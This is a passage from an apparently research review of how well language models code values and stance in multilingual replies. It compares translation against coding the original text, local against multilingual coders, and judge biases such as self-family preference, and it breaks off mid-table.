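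They report that model rankings for grammar and readability were stable across languages but that rankings for coherence were not, with correlations near zero between some languages. Their own average scores do not support the claim about coherence. On that measure, the six models rank in almost the same order in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, with at most one pair trading places between any two of these languages.

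Rankings did change between languages on another measure, the judge's ability to work out the original settings from the conversation. GPT-4.1 mini did best in Estonian, Llama 3.3 in Finnish and Claude Sonnet 4 in Hungarian. The judge may not be the cause, because each conversation was new and a model may have followed its instructions better in one language than in another. Six judges got nearly identical results on the Finnish conversations, which would also fit a problem in the text. Only a strict parallel-text test could separate the judge's bias from differences in the conversations.

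In one of their checks, translating the judge's instructions into Estonian changed its scores for the same conversations by less than 0.05. This makes it less likely that translated instructions caused the half-point shifts between 23 languages, although the check covered only one judge and one language.

### Why different languages come out ahead

These results conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. A judge can be both most accurate and strictest in English. It can also prefer Chinese when two answers are equally good, and English when it must choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Yin's judges could declare a tie and usually did, but the judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* had to pick one answer.

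Findings about scores conflict, however. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several studies, including Fu and Liu's, as evidence that judges give lower scores to text in languages with less training data. Zhou and colleagues found that judges give such text higher scores.

The choice of answers may explain this. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, while the 23-language averages cover only the worse answer in each pair. A judge that is weak in a language will be worse at telling good answers from bad ones, so its scores for both will move towards the middle. Suppose it gives a good answer 4.8 and a bad one 2.0 in English, but 4.2 and 2.8 in Hebrew. It would seem generous in Hebrew if a study used only bad answers, and strict if the study used only good ones.

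Two results from the 23-language study fit this explanation. With each language's average removed, the reward models' scores varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. The models were also worse at choosing between answers in some of the languages to which they gave high scores. One model, URM, picked the better chat answer 97% of the time in English but only 56% in Hebrew. The explanation is still a conjecture, because Zhou and colleagues do not report language averages for the better answers.

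With value labels, the same weakness would lower the coder's hit rate and raise its false-positive rate, so whether it overcounts or undercounts a value would depend on how common that value is as well as on the language.

### From quality to values

These five studies measured whether answers were good, correct, coherent or well written, not which values they expressed, so their numbers do not transfer directly to value coding. A coder that gives Hindi answers an extra half point for quality may not also rate them as more deferential.

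The risk is clearest for labels that overlap with quality, such as "helpfulness" and "professionalism". A coder that rates the same answer higher in Hindi may also be more likely to label it professional. There is much less reason to expect this pattern for family loyalty or religious respect.

Values may also be harder to code consistently than quality. Gureja and colleagues found that models' preferences changed most between languages on open-ended chat, and less on reasoning and safety, where the right answer is easier to verify. In Fu and Liu's tests, grades were less consistent than yes-or-no verdicts. The wider gaps that *Fairness or Fluency?* found in social subjects also suggest that values are harder to code consistently, because coding them takes social knowledge too.

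Parallel tests on values are possible. Anthropic has run one on translated conversations. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) concludes that texts labelled with moral foundations keep their moral meaning when a language model translates them from English into Polish. For stance, *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) uses parallel European Parliament texts in 21 languages. These are more useful starting points for a study of values than exam questions.

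### What translation leaves out

A coder can pass a parallel-text test and still misread text that people or models write directly in the language, because translations may lack the phrasing that misleads it. Suppose a coder mistakes polite Hindi for deference. A Hindi translation of "sit down with your parents and hear what they think" may keep the directness of the English and so not trigger the mistake. A reply composed in Hindi might instead suggest asking for the parents' blessing, which would not appear in the test.

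LLM judges respond differently to translated and original text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, had GPT-4o compare human-written text in 30 languages with versions that had gone through machine translation. GPT-4o showed little bias in languages with plenty of training data, but favoured the machine versions much more often in languages with less. The machine versions that judges preferred also tended to be closer to English in the model's internal representations. A coder may therefore handle translated test material more easily than the replies it will later code, especially in the languages where researchers most need the test.

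Selecting texts that translate well adds to the problem. Gureja and colleagues removed prompts with concepts specific to English, which made the language versions more comparable but also removed material in which culture matters. A test set written first in English also contains few concepts specific to Hindi or Yoruba.

How much this matters depends on how the model under test writes. Native speakers who read Chung and Freienthal's Estonian conversations found them logical but too formal, with phrases that seemed to come from English. Claude's replies have shown the same tendency. Translated test material is closer to what such models actually write, but it will become less so as models learn to write more naturally.

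Translation also unavoidably changes some content. Hindi has three common words for "you", which differ in respect and familiarity, so a translator has to choose one without knowing from the English which is meant. If the coder then finds more respect in the Hindi version, it may be right. Bilingual readers therefore need to judge whether both versions deserve the same label, as well as whether the translation is accurate. Researchers can also start with replies written in Hindi and translate them into English. The coder then reads natural Hindi, but the English versions lose idiom and politeness instead.

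## Coding the original or an English translation

Because most coders read English best, researchers often translate every reply into English before coding it, an approach they call translate-test. They then need only one codebook and one set of instructions, and colleagues who read only English can check the labels. But the coder never sees the original reply. If the translation drops or changes the words that express a value, the coder can give the wrong label even after reading the English correctly.

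A coder who works from the original, by contrast, sees everything but may misread it. Which problem is worse depends on the translator, the coder and the value being coded.

### What a translation can lose

Suppose the model being tested replies in Hindi to the woman with the job offer: *Haan kehne se pehle ghar ke badon ka aashirvaad zaroor le lijiye. Unki bhi umar ho rahi hai.* A fairly literal translation is "Before saying yes, do take the blessing of the elders of the house. They are getting on in years too." A translation program might produce "Before you accept, make sure you get your family's approval. They are getting older too."

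The English is fluent and would probably pass a quick check, but it changes the meaning of the idiom. People can seek their elders' blessing for a decision they have already made, whereas "approval" suggests that the family could refuse. A coder might label the Hindi as respect for tradition and the English as deference to authority. The second sentence is a gentle way of saying that the parents may soon need their daughter nearby. The translation keeps the words, but a coder may miss the hint of duty if it reads them as an English speaker would.

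*Lijiye* is a respectful form of command that English lacks, so a coder reading the translation can't tell how politely the model addressed the woman. This loss can help when the coder would otherwise mistake Hindi courtesy for deference. Hindi speakers also soften requests with small words such as *zara* ("just" or "a little"). Leaving these words out of the translation can turn a suggestion into an order, while translating each one literally can make firm advice sound hesitant.

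A grammatical translation can still change the emotional tone. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate English social media posts into Polish, and one writer's neutral "sleeping with her" became a coarse expression. A coder reading the Polish version could easily think worse of the writer's attitude than one reading the English.

### Evidence that moral content survives

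That study's overall result is still encouraging. Claude translated about 50,000 posts into Polish for roughly $200. The author then trained simple classifiers to detect each of the five moral foundations, one set on the English posts and another on the Polish translations. He measured the chance that a classifier would rank a post with a given foundation above a post without it. Across all the posts from each platform, that chance was at most 0.019 lower in Polish. The drop was largest for authority on both Reddit and Twitter, and reached 0.047 in one group of tweets.

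The study attributes the drop for authority to differences in how Poles express it. That seems unlikely, because the Polish posts were translations of English ones and kept the labels annotators had given the English originals. Meaning lost in translation, or software that handles Polish less well, would explain the drop more simply.

These results are also weak evidence about the share of posts that a coder would label. The Polish classifiers learned from Polish examples, so if the translations were consistently harsher than the originals, the classifiers would have adjusted, whereas a language model applying a codebook written for English would not. A measure based on ranking also misses any shift that affects all posts equally. No Polish speaker recoded the translations, so the study cannot show whether Polish readers would see the same foundations in them.

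### The same comments in four languages

Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026), in *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, ran a more direct test, in which models coded the same texts in the original and in translation. They collected 300 reader comments in Luxembourgish, with 1,524 sentences in total, from the website of the broadcaster RTL. Half of the comments discussed language use in Luxembourg. Two expert annotators coded each sentence in that half for one of five beliefs about language, or for none:

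- identity: Luxembourgish is part of what makes the nation, or the writer personally prefers it;
- vitality: the language is in decline or needs protection;
- belonging: newcomers must learn it to be part of society;
- responsibility: a particular group is to blame for the state of the language, or has to fix it;
- recognition: a language has, or deserves, a certain status.

Although these are not values from Schwartz's list, they are normative and people often only imply them, so the task resembles value coding. People also found the task hard, and the two annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.66.

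Translating this material is especially risky because the choice of language carries meaning in Luxembourg. Commenters often quote the phrase *En français, s'il vous plaît* ("In French, please"), which shop and restaurant staff say to customers who speak Luxembourgish. For many Luxembourgish speakers, it stands for an unwillingness to integrate. In a French translation of such a comment, the quotation no longer stands out from the text around it. Translation also removes the original spelling, which can express an attitude to Luxembourgish.

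Milano and colleagues translated the comments with Google Translate, then corrected the names of countries and languages. Four models coded the original and translated comments, always with English instructions. The scores below are weighted F1, which is the average of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by how common each category is.

| Text the coder read | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-Next | Magistral |
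|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourgish original | 0.558 | 0.537 | 0.500 | 0.436 |
| German translation | 0.551 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.450 |
| French translation | 0.585 | 0.507 | 0.532 | 0.461 |
| English translation | 0.596 | 0.490 | 0.514 | 0.462 |

GPT-5 did best with the English translation and DeepSeek-V3 with the original, so a researcher who tested only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The differences are small. GPT-5's gain of 0.038 is equivalent to labelling very roughly four more sentences per hundred correctly. Milano and colleagues concluded that translation brought no significant improvement and that keeping the original seemed more appropriate.

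They offer two explanations. Luxembourgish is closely related to German, so the models may already read it fairly well, and the translations may have lost some of the social meaning. If lost meaning were the main problem, better translations should help. The researchers had revised the translations of about 700 sentences by hand, including the wording that expressed beliefs about language. On these sentences, GPT-5 scored 0.783 in English and 0.780 in Luxembourgish. On the others, it scored 0.829 and 0.797, so its advantage in English came almost entirely from the translations that had received only light corrections. DeepSeek-V3 did about 0.02 worse in English than in Luxembourgish on both sets. (All these scores are higher than those in the table because they include comments on other subjects, which the models rarely mislabelled.)

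Milano and colleagues infer that the quality of the translation made no difference. The evidence is weak because the two sets contain different sentences with a different mix of categories. Qwen3-Next also gained much more on the revised set, from 0.661 in Luxembourgish to 0.740 in English. A better test would code the same sentences before and after the revision.

Some errors have little to do with language. One commenter wrote that Luxembourgish belongs to the country's culture and must survive. The annotators coded this as vitality, but all four models coded it as identity when given the original. The meaning is just as clear in English, and translation can't fix the error because the difficulty is in telling the two categories apart.

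### Why translated text can look easier to code

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, report a result that at first seems to favour translation much more strongly. They trained small language models to detect the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory. Their data were 74,231 English sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Only 14% were originally in English, and the rest were machine-translated from eight other languages. Their basic model had a macro F1 of 0.320 on the translated sentences and 0.254 on the English originals.

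The translated sentences contained more values, which explains the difference in F1. Of the translated sentences, 54.4% expressed at least one value, compared with 28.3% of the English originals. On average, any one of the 19 values appeared in 3.29% of the translated sentences and 1.56% of the English ones. F1 tends to be lower for rarer values, even when a coder reads both sets equally well. For example, if a coder had a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 on both sets, 46% of its labels would be right in the translated set, for an F1 of 0.48, but only 28% in the English set, for an F1 of 0.36.

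The advantage disappeared when Yeste and Rosso matched the two sets on the number of values per sentence. In three training runs, the translated sentences scored 0.001, 0.011 and 0.032 below the English ones. They found no evidence that translation made the values harder to detect.

This comparison does not tell researchers whether to translate, because it sets, for example, a Turkish article in English translation against a different article written in English, rather than against the Turkish original. The outlets, topics and annotators differ too, and matching on the number of values does not remove those differences. Scores on the translated sentences ranged from 0.231 for Italian to 0.361 for Hebrew, a much wider gap than that between translated and original text. The models were also trained mostly on translated sentences, which may have made such text easier for them.

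Scores also differed widely between values, which the average doesn't show. The model did best on protecting nature (0.578) and tradition (0.466), which have a distinctive vocabulary that most translations would keep. It did very badly on humility (0.021) and on interpersonal conformity (0.151), which means avoiding upsetting others. Writers tend to imply these two values rather than state them, so a translator is more likely to obscure them. The model detected so few of them in any text that losing them in translation would barely lower the average.

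### What native speakers change

*Pushback in a Haystack* is closer to a study of values because it codes replies from language models. Its coder read the replies in their original languages. But for each language other than English, a lead annotator first labeled an English translation of 200 lines, and the two native speakers started from those labels.

The native speakers sometimes changed those labels, more often in German and Chinese than in Hindi and Yoruba. Besides the German adjectives that the lead annotator had counted as praise, the paper gives four examples in which both native speakers rejected the label based on the English. In one, a German reply calls an association "surprising". In another, a Chinese reply says an idea "can even be said to contradict" basic axioms. In all four, the coder's decision, based on the original text, matched the native speakers'. When both Hindi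 or both Yoruba annotators disagreed with the lead annotator, the cause was usually an ordinary mistake, such as a missed phrase, rather than the translation.

Four chosen examples do not show how often translation changes a label. The paper describes such cases as uncommon but does not count them. Annotators may also have missed some, because people who see a suggested label are likely to keep it if it seems acceptable. Having native speakers code the original first, without seeing the English labels, would give a fairer estimate.

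Even a small effect could matter here because the study compared how models correct false statements in different languages. When models corrected a false statement in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, they mostly did so only indirectly, for instance by calling the claim controversial. A translator who turned such hedges into plain corrections would remove much of the difference between the languages. Coding the original does not fully solve the problem, because indirect phrases were also hard for the coder to recognise. In Yoruba, the coder's average kappa with the two annotators was 0.77 for explicit refutation and 0.57 for indirect pushback.

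Replies from models may lose less in translation than text by native speakers does. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to distinguish human translations from text by native speakers. In German and Spanish, the classifiers were more than 99% accurate. They labelled as translations 60.2% of the texts that Gemini 2.0 Flash had written directly in German, and 37.6% of Llama 3.3's. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. If a German reply already follows English habits of phrasing, translating it into English probably changes it less than it would change a Luxembourgish reader's comment.

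This is only partly reassuring. Most of the signs were subtle, such as how often a text uses *auch* ("also"), and they do not show that the models' politeness or idioms were also English. A German speaker who read a small sample of Gemini's sentences thought none were translations. Rates were also lower in Greek and Pashto, so researchers need to test translation on replies from the model and languages they are studying.

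### Equal accuracy, different profiles

Most of these studies compare how accurate the labels are when coding the original text or its English translation. But even when both approaches have the same F1, they can give different estimates of how often a value appears, just as coding in two different languages can.

In an invented example, 60 of 200 Hindi replies express deference. When the coder reads the originals, it labels 80 replies as deferential and is right about 49 of them. When it reads English translations, it labels 40 and is right about 35. F1 is 0.70 both times, but the coder reports deference in 40% of the originals and 20% of the translations. If the model under test is also deferential in 30% of its English replies, the true share is the same in both languages, but coding the originals makes the model seem more deferential in Hindi than in English, and coding the translations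 makes it seem less so.

The Luxembourgish study has a real example of this, although it compares two coders rather than two routes. For the identity category, F1 averaged 0.41 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.42 for GPT-5 across the four versions of the text. DeepSeek-V3 had a recall of 0.526 and a precision of 0.338, while GPT-5 had a recall of 0.362 and a precision of 0.504. Recall divided by precision gives how often a coder used a label relative to the annotators. DeepSeek-V3 used "identity" about 1.6 times as often as they did, and GPT-5 about 0.7 times as often. The annotators gave 49 sentences this label, so DeepSeek-V3 would have given it to roughly 76 and GPT-5 to roughly 35. Researchers who test two routes should therefore publish the share of each value on both, along with the F1 scores.

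Few studies code both the original and an English translation. *Pushback in a Haystack* coded only the originals. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) translated models' moral answers into English before Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them. It checked for translation bias by comparing a random sample of non-English answers with their English counterparts and found only small differences. A spot check like this can catch large errors, but small differences can still distort an average if they all go in the same direction.

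*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing profiles. The researchers gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, each in eight languages. Software translated the non-English replies into English, and GPT-4.1 then scored all the replies from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English.

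To check whether translation had affected the scores, Samway and colleagues had another model, Gemma 3 27B, score the replies both in the original language and in English. The two sets of scores were similar in most languages. In Zulu, however, the English versions had a higher average endorsement and more extreme scores, so translation alone can make a model seem more willing to restrict rights. The English scores may also have been the more accurate ones, since Gemma may read Zulu poorly and the researchers had no Zulu reference codes to compare the scores with. For the other languages, the check makes it less likely that translation caused the differences in scores, provided that translation affects GPT-4.1's scoring as it affects Gemma's.

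The same study shows how a translation error can get past a common check. One English scenario describes a hurricane that leaves much of a country "without power". Google Translate's Chinese version uses *quanli*, which means power in the sense of authority, not electricity. This matters because the scenario is about government control. Samway and colleagues checked their translations by translating them back into English and measuring how similar the result was to the original. Chinese had the second-highest average similarity. But *quanli* translates back as "power", so this check would miss an error that someone who reads Chinese would notice immediately.

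### When each route is defensible

Coding the original is the better default if the coder reads the language well and native speakers can check a sample. This applies most to values that replies express through politeness, hedging or hints, because a translation can drop these cues. Coding the original also removes a step that can introduce errors. *MegaWika 2* (2025), a multilingual collection of Wikipedia articles and their sources, compared models' quality ratings of original sources with ratings of English translations. It found little difference and kept the originals, partly to avoid translation errors.

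Translation is defensible if the coder reads the language poorly, a good translator is available and the replies state their position outright. A translation will usually preserve whether a reply supports a curfew, but it may not preserve how much respect the reply shows to the user's parents. As in a parallel-text test, bilingual readers should check that each translated reply keeps its label as well as its meaning. Researchers have to repeat the comparison when they change coders. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 are now well behind the best models, and newer ones may read and translate small languages better.

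A study that translates its Hindi replies but not its English ones treats the two languages differently. To see how much this matters, researchers can translate some English replies into Hindi and back, then code them before and after. If the share of deferential replies changes, translation caused at least part of the change, although two translations will usually do more damage than one. Coding each language in whichever form is more accurate, original or translated, has a similar drawback. Each figure may improve, but the remaining errors can skew the figures in different directions.

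If neither the original nor the English translation is clearly better to code, researchers can code a few hundred replies per language both ways and compare the labels, as in a parallel-text test. A difference between languages that appears in both sets of labels is unlikely to come from translation, though it could come from mistakes the coder makes in both. If the difference appears in only one set, native speakers should code the replies whose two labels differ before anyone reports the difference as a finding about the model.

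## Choosing the model that codes: English-dominant, multilingual or local

Researchers who code replies in their original language need a model that reads that language well, and can choose from three kinds. English-dominant coders, such as Llama, are trained mostly on English text but can read many other languages. Multilingual coders, such as Aya Expanse, are designed to cover many languages. Local coders, such as JAIS for Arabic, specialise in one language or region. The categories overlap because developers often build a local coder by training an English-dominant one further on local text.

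A good coding model can read the language, recognize what a phrase implies in its culture, follow the codebook and keep its own biases out of the labels. A model may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a response in Hindi might advise someone to seek the elders' blessing before accepting a job. A model with weak Hindi may miss the idiom, and one with fluent Hindi but little knowledge of Indian families may misread it as advice to ask for permission. A local model may interpret the phrase correctly but label it "respect for elders", which isn't in the codebook. It may also label advice about parents as family duty when the advice doesn't express that value.

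English-dominant, multilingual and local models can all be biased coders. Local models should have the advantage in reading the language and knowing the culture, but many are smaller than the leading English-dominant models, and smaller models tend to follow a long codebook less reliably. Multilingual models should read more evenly across languages, but they can still be weak in the language a study needs.

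A coder's accuracy on cultural material also seems to depend on the language of the text. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of culture-specific tasks in 14 languages, accuracy fell from 44.5% to 36.4% when English translations replaced the original questions. A local coder may therefore lose much of its advantage when it works from English translations.

### A Basque coder and the model it came from

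Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, tested what local training adds. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Latxa 8B, a version of the same model that its developers had trained further on Basque. They first taught both models to judge, using a collection of 100,000 answers, each with a score from 1 to 5 and a rubric. They had machine-translated this English collection into Spanish and Basque, so they could vary the language of the training judgments. The models then scored 500 new answers in each language. In Basque, their scores correlated with the reference scores as follows:

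| Language of the training judgments | Latxa 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.765 | 0.556 |
| Basque only | 0.761 | 0.683 |
| English, Spanish and Basque | 0.805 | 0.732 |

Training on Basque judgments did not improve Latxa but helped Llama a lot, which cut the gap between them from 0.21 to 0.08. Even so, Latxa did better after training in English than Llama did after training in Basque. A team that can't do both would probably gain more from using a model that already works well in the language than from translating training examples.

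Knowledge of Basque may not explain the whole gap. After training on English judgments, Latxa also outscored Llama in Spanish, by 0.775 to 0.447, although its developers had adapted it to Basque. A third model, DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama, reached 0.766 in Spanish after the same training. Llama 8B evidently had some trouble applying its English training to other languages, which could have lowered its Basque score too.

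Another weakness is that no human assigned the reference scores. GPT-4o wrote each answer to fit a particular score, and professional translators corrected the machine translations. The training data also came from GPT models, so a high correlation partly shows that a judge has learned GPT's standard for a good answer.

Zubiaga and colleagues also used a second test set with human scores, although people had scored the English originals, not the Basque translations. On this set, the larger 70B versions of both models judged without extra training. In Basque, Latxa's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.372 and Llama's at 0.417, though the paper elsewhere gives 0.424 for Latxa, which would make the two about equal. GPT-5.2, a general model that is no longer among the best, reached 0.606, and the multilingual judge M-Prometheus reached 0.227.

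Training the larger Latxa model as a judge lowered its correlation in Basque on this second set from 0.424 to 0.336, and the model gave more and more answers the top score. A coder trained on one codebook may therefore not apply another one well.

These results all concern the quality of answers, so the figure of 0.765 is not direct evidence about coding values. But the study shows that local training can help a small coder considerably, and that the advantage may disappear in a larger one.

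### Three coders on Arabic tweets

In *Mawqif-XT*, Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) compared three models on coding stance, which is closer to values. They collected 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a school year with three terms. Three annotators labelled each tweet as for, against or neither, and a fourth settled disagreements. Llama 3.3 70B (English-dominant), the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 72B (multilingual) and JAIS 70B (local) then coded the tweets with the same prompt and no examples. The scores below are the average F1 for the "for" and "against" labels.

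| Topic | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 | JAIS | Agreement among annotators (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women driving | 0.671 | 0.737 | 0.727 | 0.479 |
| Electric cars | 0.674 | 0.806 | 0.713 | 0.479 |
| Three school terms | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.698 | 0.711 |

JAIS beat Llama on every topic, which supports the case for local coders, but it did not beat Qwen overall. With fewer than 360 tweets per topic, the small differences between JAIS and Qwen on women driving and school terms could be due to chance. MARBERT, a much smaller Arabic model trained on labelled tweets about other topics, did better than all three on school terms (0.741).

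The ranking also depends on whether neutral tweets count. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a contest that used the same tweets, includes F1 for all three labels. On women driving, JAIS then comes first with 0.571, ahead of Qwen with 0.544 and Llama with 0.492. The most common error in the contest was assigning a stance to neutral tweets, such as news reports. Human annotators also had trouble with this distinction, and two-thirds of their disagreements about stance were over whether a tweet took a side. In a study of values, the equivalent error would be coding a value in text that expresses none.

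The best contest entries scored 0.899 on women driving and 0.940 on the other two topics combined, far above any of the three coders in the table. They used newer models, often several at once, and many added examples or background on the topic. One leading team combined GPT and Claude models, and another combined Google's Gemma 4 with Qwen and ALLaM, a small Arabic model. These scores are somewhat inflated because the first team used the public leaderboard to work out what kinds of mistakes it was making and adjusted its labels, which nobody can do in a real study. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a recent model and a good prompt matter more than where the coder comes from.

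Albalawi and colleagues also report that Arabic models were better at handling dialect, while the leading general models were better at irony. They base this on reading through errors, not on a controlled test. They don't say whether JAIS and Llama tended to err towards different sides, which matters most for a study of values.

### Slant and the coder's origin

A local model's codes may reflect political or moral assumptions common in its region. If the native speakers who write the reference codes hold the same assumptions, the model will do well in validation even though both sets of codes share the same bias.

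Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, coded replies about the war in Ukraine with a codebook that counts support for a negotiated end with territorial concessions as pro-Russian. In a country where most people consider that position moderate, a coder might label such a reply neutral, and local annotators might agree. Their agreement would show that the coder reads the reply as local people do, but not that it applied the codebook correctly. Annotators with different political views would be more likely to expose the error.

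Chalkidis had DeepSeek V4 Pro from China, Mistral Large 3 from France and Nemotron 3 Ultra from the United States label the same English replies by GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 on six political topics. On a scale from −2 to +2, DeepSeek's average for GPT's replies differed from the majority verdict by only 0.07 across topics and prompt types, and by 0.32 at most. It leaned very slightly towards Russia (0.04) and the Palestinians (0.03), but also towards the United States and Israel in their conflict with Iran (0.04). These figures understate the differences a little because DeepSeek's own vote counts towards the majority.

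The coders agreed least on Russia and Ukraine, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.60 for one set of prompts and 0.72 for the other, compared with 0.91 and 0.82 overall. Like kappa, alpha can fall simply because most replies take the same side, as many did here. The study has no human labels for these replies, so it cannot show which coder was right.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) found a much larger difference between an American and a Chinese coder. Seven models analysed invented conflicts twice, with the two countries' roles swapped the second time. Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 then scored each pair of analyses from 0 to 15 for how unequally it treated the countries. GLM's average scores were 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude's, depending on the model under test. Yet the two coders ranked the seven models almost identically (correlation 0.93),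 and their scores led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons.

GLM gave higher bias scores than Claude, and the difference had little to do with favoring particular countries, since Claude's scores hardly changed when Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names. This difference would matter a great deal in a study that gave each language its own local coder. If GLM coded the Chinese replies and Claude the English ones, the Chinese replies would seem about two points more biased even if the two sets were identical. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) used a single multilingual classifier for all its languages, partly for consistency. A single coder can still make different errors in each language, but it doesn't add the difference between two coders.

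The country where a model was developed is a poor predictor of its bias as a coder. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), GPT-5 gave policies an average approval of 80.5 when the United States endorsed them and 66.6 when China did. Claude and Gemini also rated policies lower when China endorsed them, but DeepSeek did not when asked only for a number. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, four models agreed less with statements when told that a person from China had written them, and DeepSeek's agreement fell the most, by about 24% on politics and international relations. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two values surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models, and all twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

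Regional differences do appear in some moral judgements. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) asked five models how acceptable various actions were. DeepSeek was modestly stricter than the four Western models on Mandarin scenarios about institutions. The reported effect size implies that a random DeepSeek rating would be stricter than a random Western one about 58% of the time. These studies measured the models' own opinions, which may or may not affect how they label someone else's text.

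A model's slant can also change with the language of the text, which is the greater danger for comparisons between languages. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), models' labels for the sentiment towards politicians depended on the politicians' alignment. Overall, this bias was stronger in English, Spanish and French than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, but the multilingual Aya Expanse showed the opposite pattern.

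Using coders with different leanings does not remove a slant that they share. *PoliticsBench* (2026) chose Grok, GPT and Claude models as coders because they had different political positions in early tests. The three coders agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. But on a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, they gave a text meant to be balanced an average of 15.5, compared with 50.1 for a clearly left-leaning text. Either all three coders misplaced the centre or the text wasn't as balanced as intended.

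### The language of the instructions

Researchers should choose the instruction language separately from the coding model, since a local model can take instructions in English and an English-dominant one can take them in Basque. Zubiaga and colleagues got better results when they left the rubrics in English and translated only the material to be judged. When tested with English rubrics, models trained with English rubrics correlated with the reference scores at 0.73, versus 0.56 for those trained on fully translated material. Part of that difference may come from training and testing in the same format. English rubrics brought no clear gain on the human-scored answers.

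Prompt quality can matter more than language. *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025) tested models on finding names in historical German texts. English instructions with German examples improved recall by 5% over German instructions, but the advantage almost disappeared once the team had refined the German prompt. In many comparisons, researchers unintentionally favour English by refining the English prompt more. For example, Nemkova and colleagues chose their best prompt in English and then had professionals translate it.

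With recent models, the choice may hardly matter in major languages. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2's translations of journalism between Spanish and Chinese scored 8.33 with English or Spanish instructions and 8.20 with Chinese ones.

English instructions with examples in the text's language worked best in *Pushback in a Haystack* and are a sensible default for coding values. The instructions keep definitions identical across languages, and the examples show the coder how people express a value in the text's language. Native speakers should write or choose the examples, since translated ones may lack the idioms the coder needs to learn. But an English category such as "deference" keeps its English meaning when applied to other languages, so researchers should also try instructions in the text's language during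 the pilot.

### When the coder and the model under test are related

Many studies use a coder from the same family as a model under test. For example, *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 3 27B to code political replies from nine models, including a smaller Gemma. Human annotators accepted 59 of the 70 labels they checked, but 70 labels are too few to tell whether the coder coded the smaller Gemma's replies differently from the others. Anthropic's comparison of twenty languages likewise used Claude to code Claude's replies.

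Models used as judges often favour responses from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked eight answers to medical questions. They placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. One of the two was the judge's own answer, so some of this gap may reflect a preference for its own output rather than for its family's. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety, found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.

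Not every judge model favors output from its own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma preferred its own family's output 3.8 points more often than other judges did, and Llama 2.6 points more often, but Qwen preferred its own family's output 2.8 points less often. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to value coding because its judges decided whether answers met specific criteria. Most judges gave related models too much credit, but two Llama judges were harsher on related models when the answers were medical.

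None of these studies coded values, but a preference for a family's style could easily affect labels such as "professionalism". If the effect is equally strong in every language, it will distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between languages. Researchers can estimate it for each language by having related and unrelated coders label the same replies:

family effect = share reported by the related coder − average share reported by unrelated coders

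Suppose a Claude coder finds professionalism in 46% of Claude's Hindi replies and 31% of its English ones, while unrelated coders average 38% and 30%. The Claude coder's figure is 8 points higher in Hindi and 1 point higher in English, so 7 points of its 15-point gap between the languages depend on using a Claude coder. This could be favouritism, or Claude might label any Hindi text professional more readily. Researchers can check by repeating the comparison with another developer's replies. If the Claude coder also reports 8 points more professionalism in GPT's Hindi replies than unrelated coders do, the cause is how it reads Hindi. *CAREBench* similarly uses a regression to separate favouritism from each judge's general strictness.

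### A selection procedure

Researchers can start by shortlisting three or four coders, including a leading general model and a local or multilingual one. At least one should come from a developer whose models are not being studied. An open-weight coder is useful because others can still run the same version years later, whereas companies retire their commercial models.

The next step is a pilot on replies that native speakers have coded in the original language without seeing any coder's labels. The replies should cover the same topics as the study, because scores can vary more between topics than between coders. In *Mawqif-XT*, all three large coders scored 0.11 to 0.12 lower on women driving than on the topics in an earlier set of tweets, and the differences between coders on either set were smaller than that. For political material, the pilot should also include pairs of texts that differ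 only in the country or party they name, to reveal a slant that might not show in ordinary replies.

Researchers should then compare hit rates and false-positive rates for each category in each language. The coder with the best average may not be the best choice. Suppose a tenth of the replies in both English and Hindi express deference, and two coders make these errors:

| | Hit rate, English / Hindi | False-positive rate, English / Hindi | Reported share, English / Hindi |
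|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 95% / 85% | 3% / 12% | 12.2% / 19.3% |
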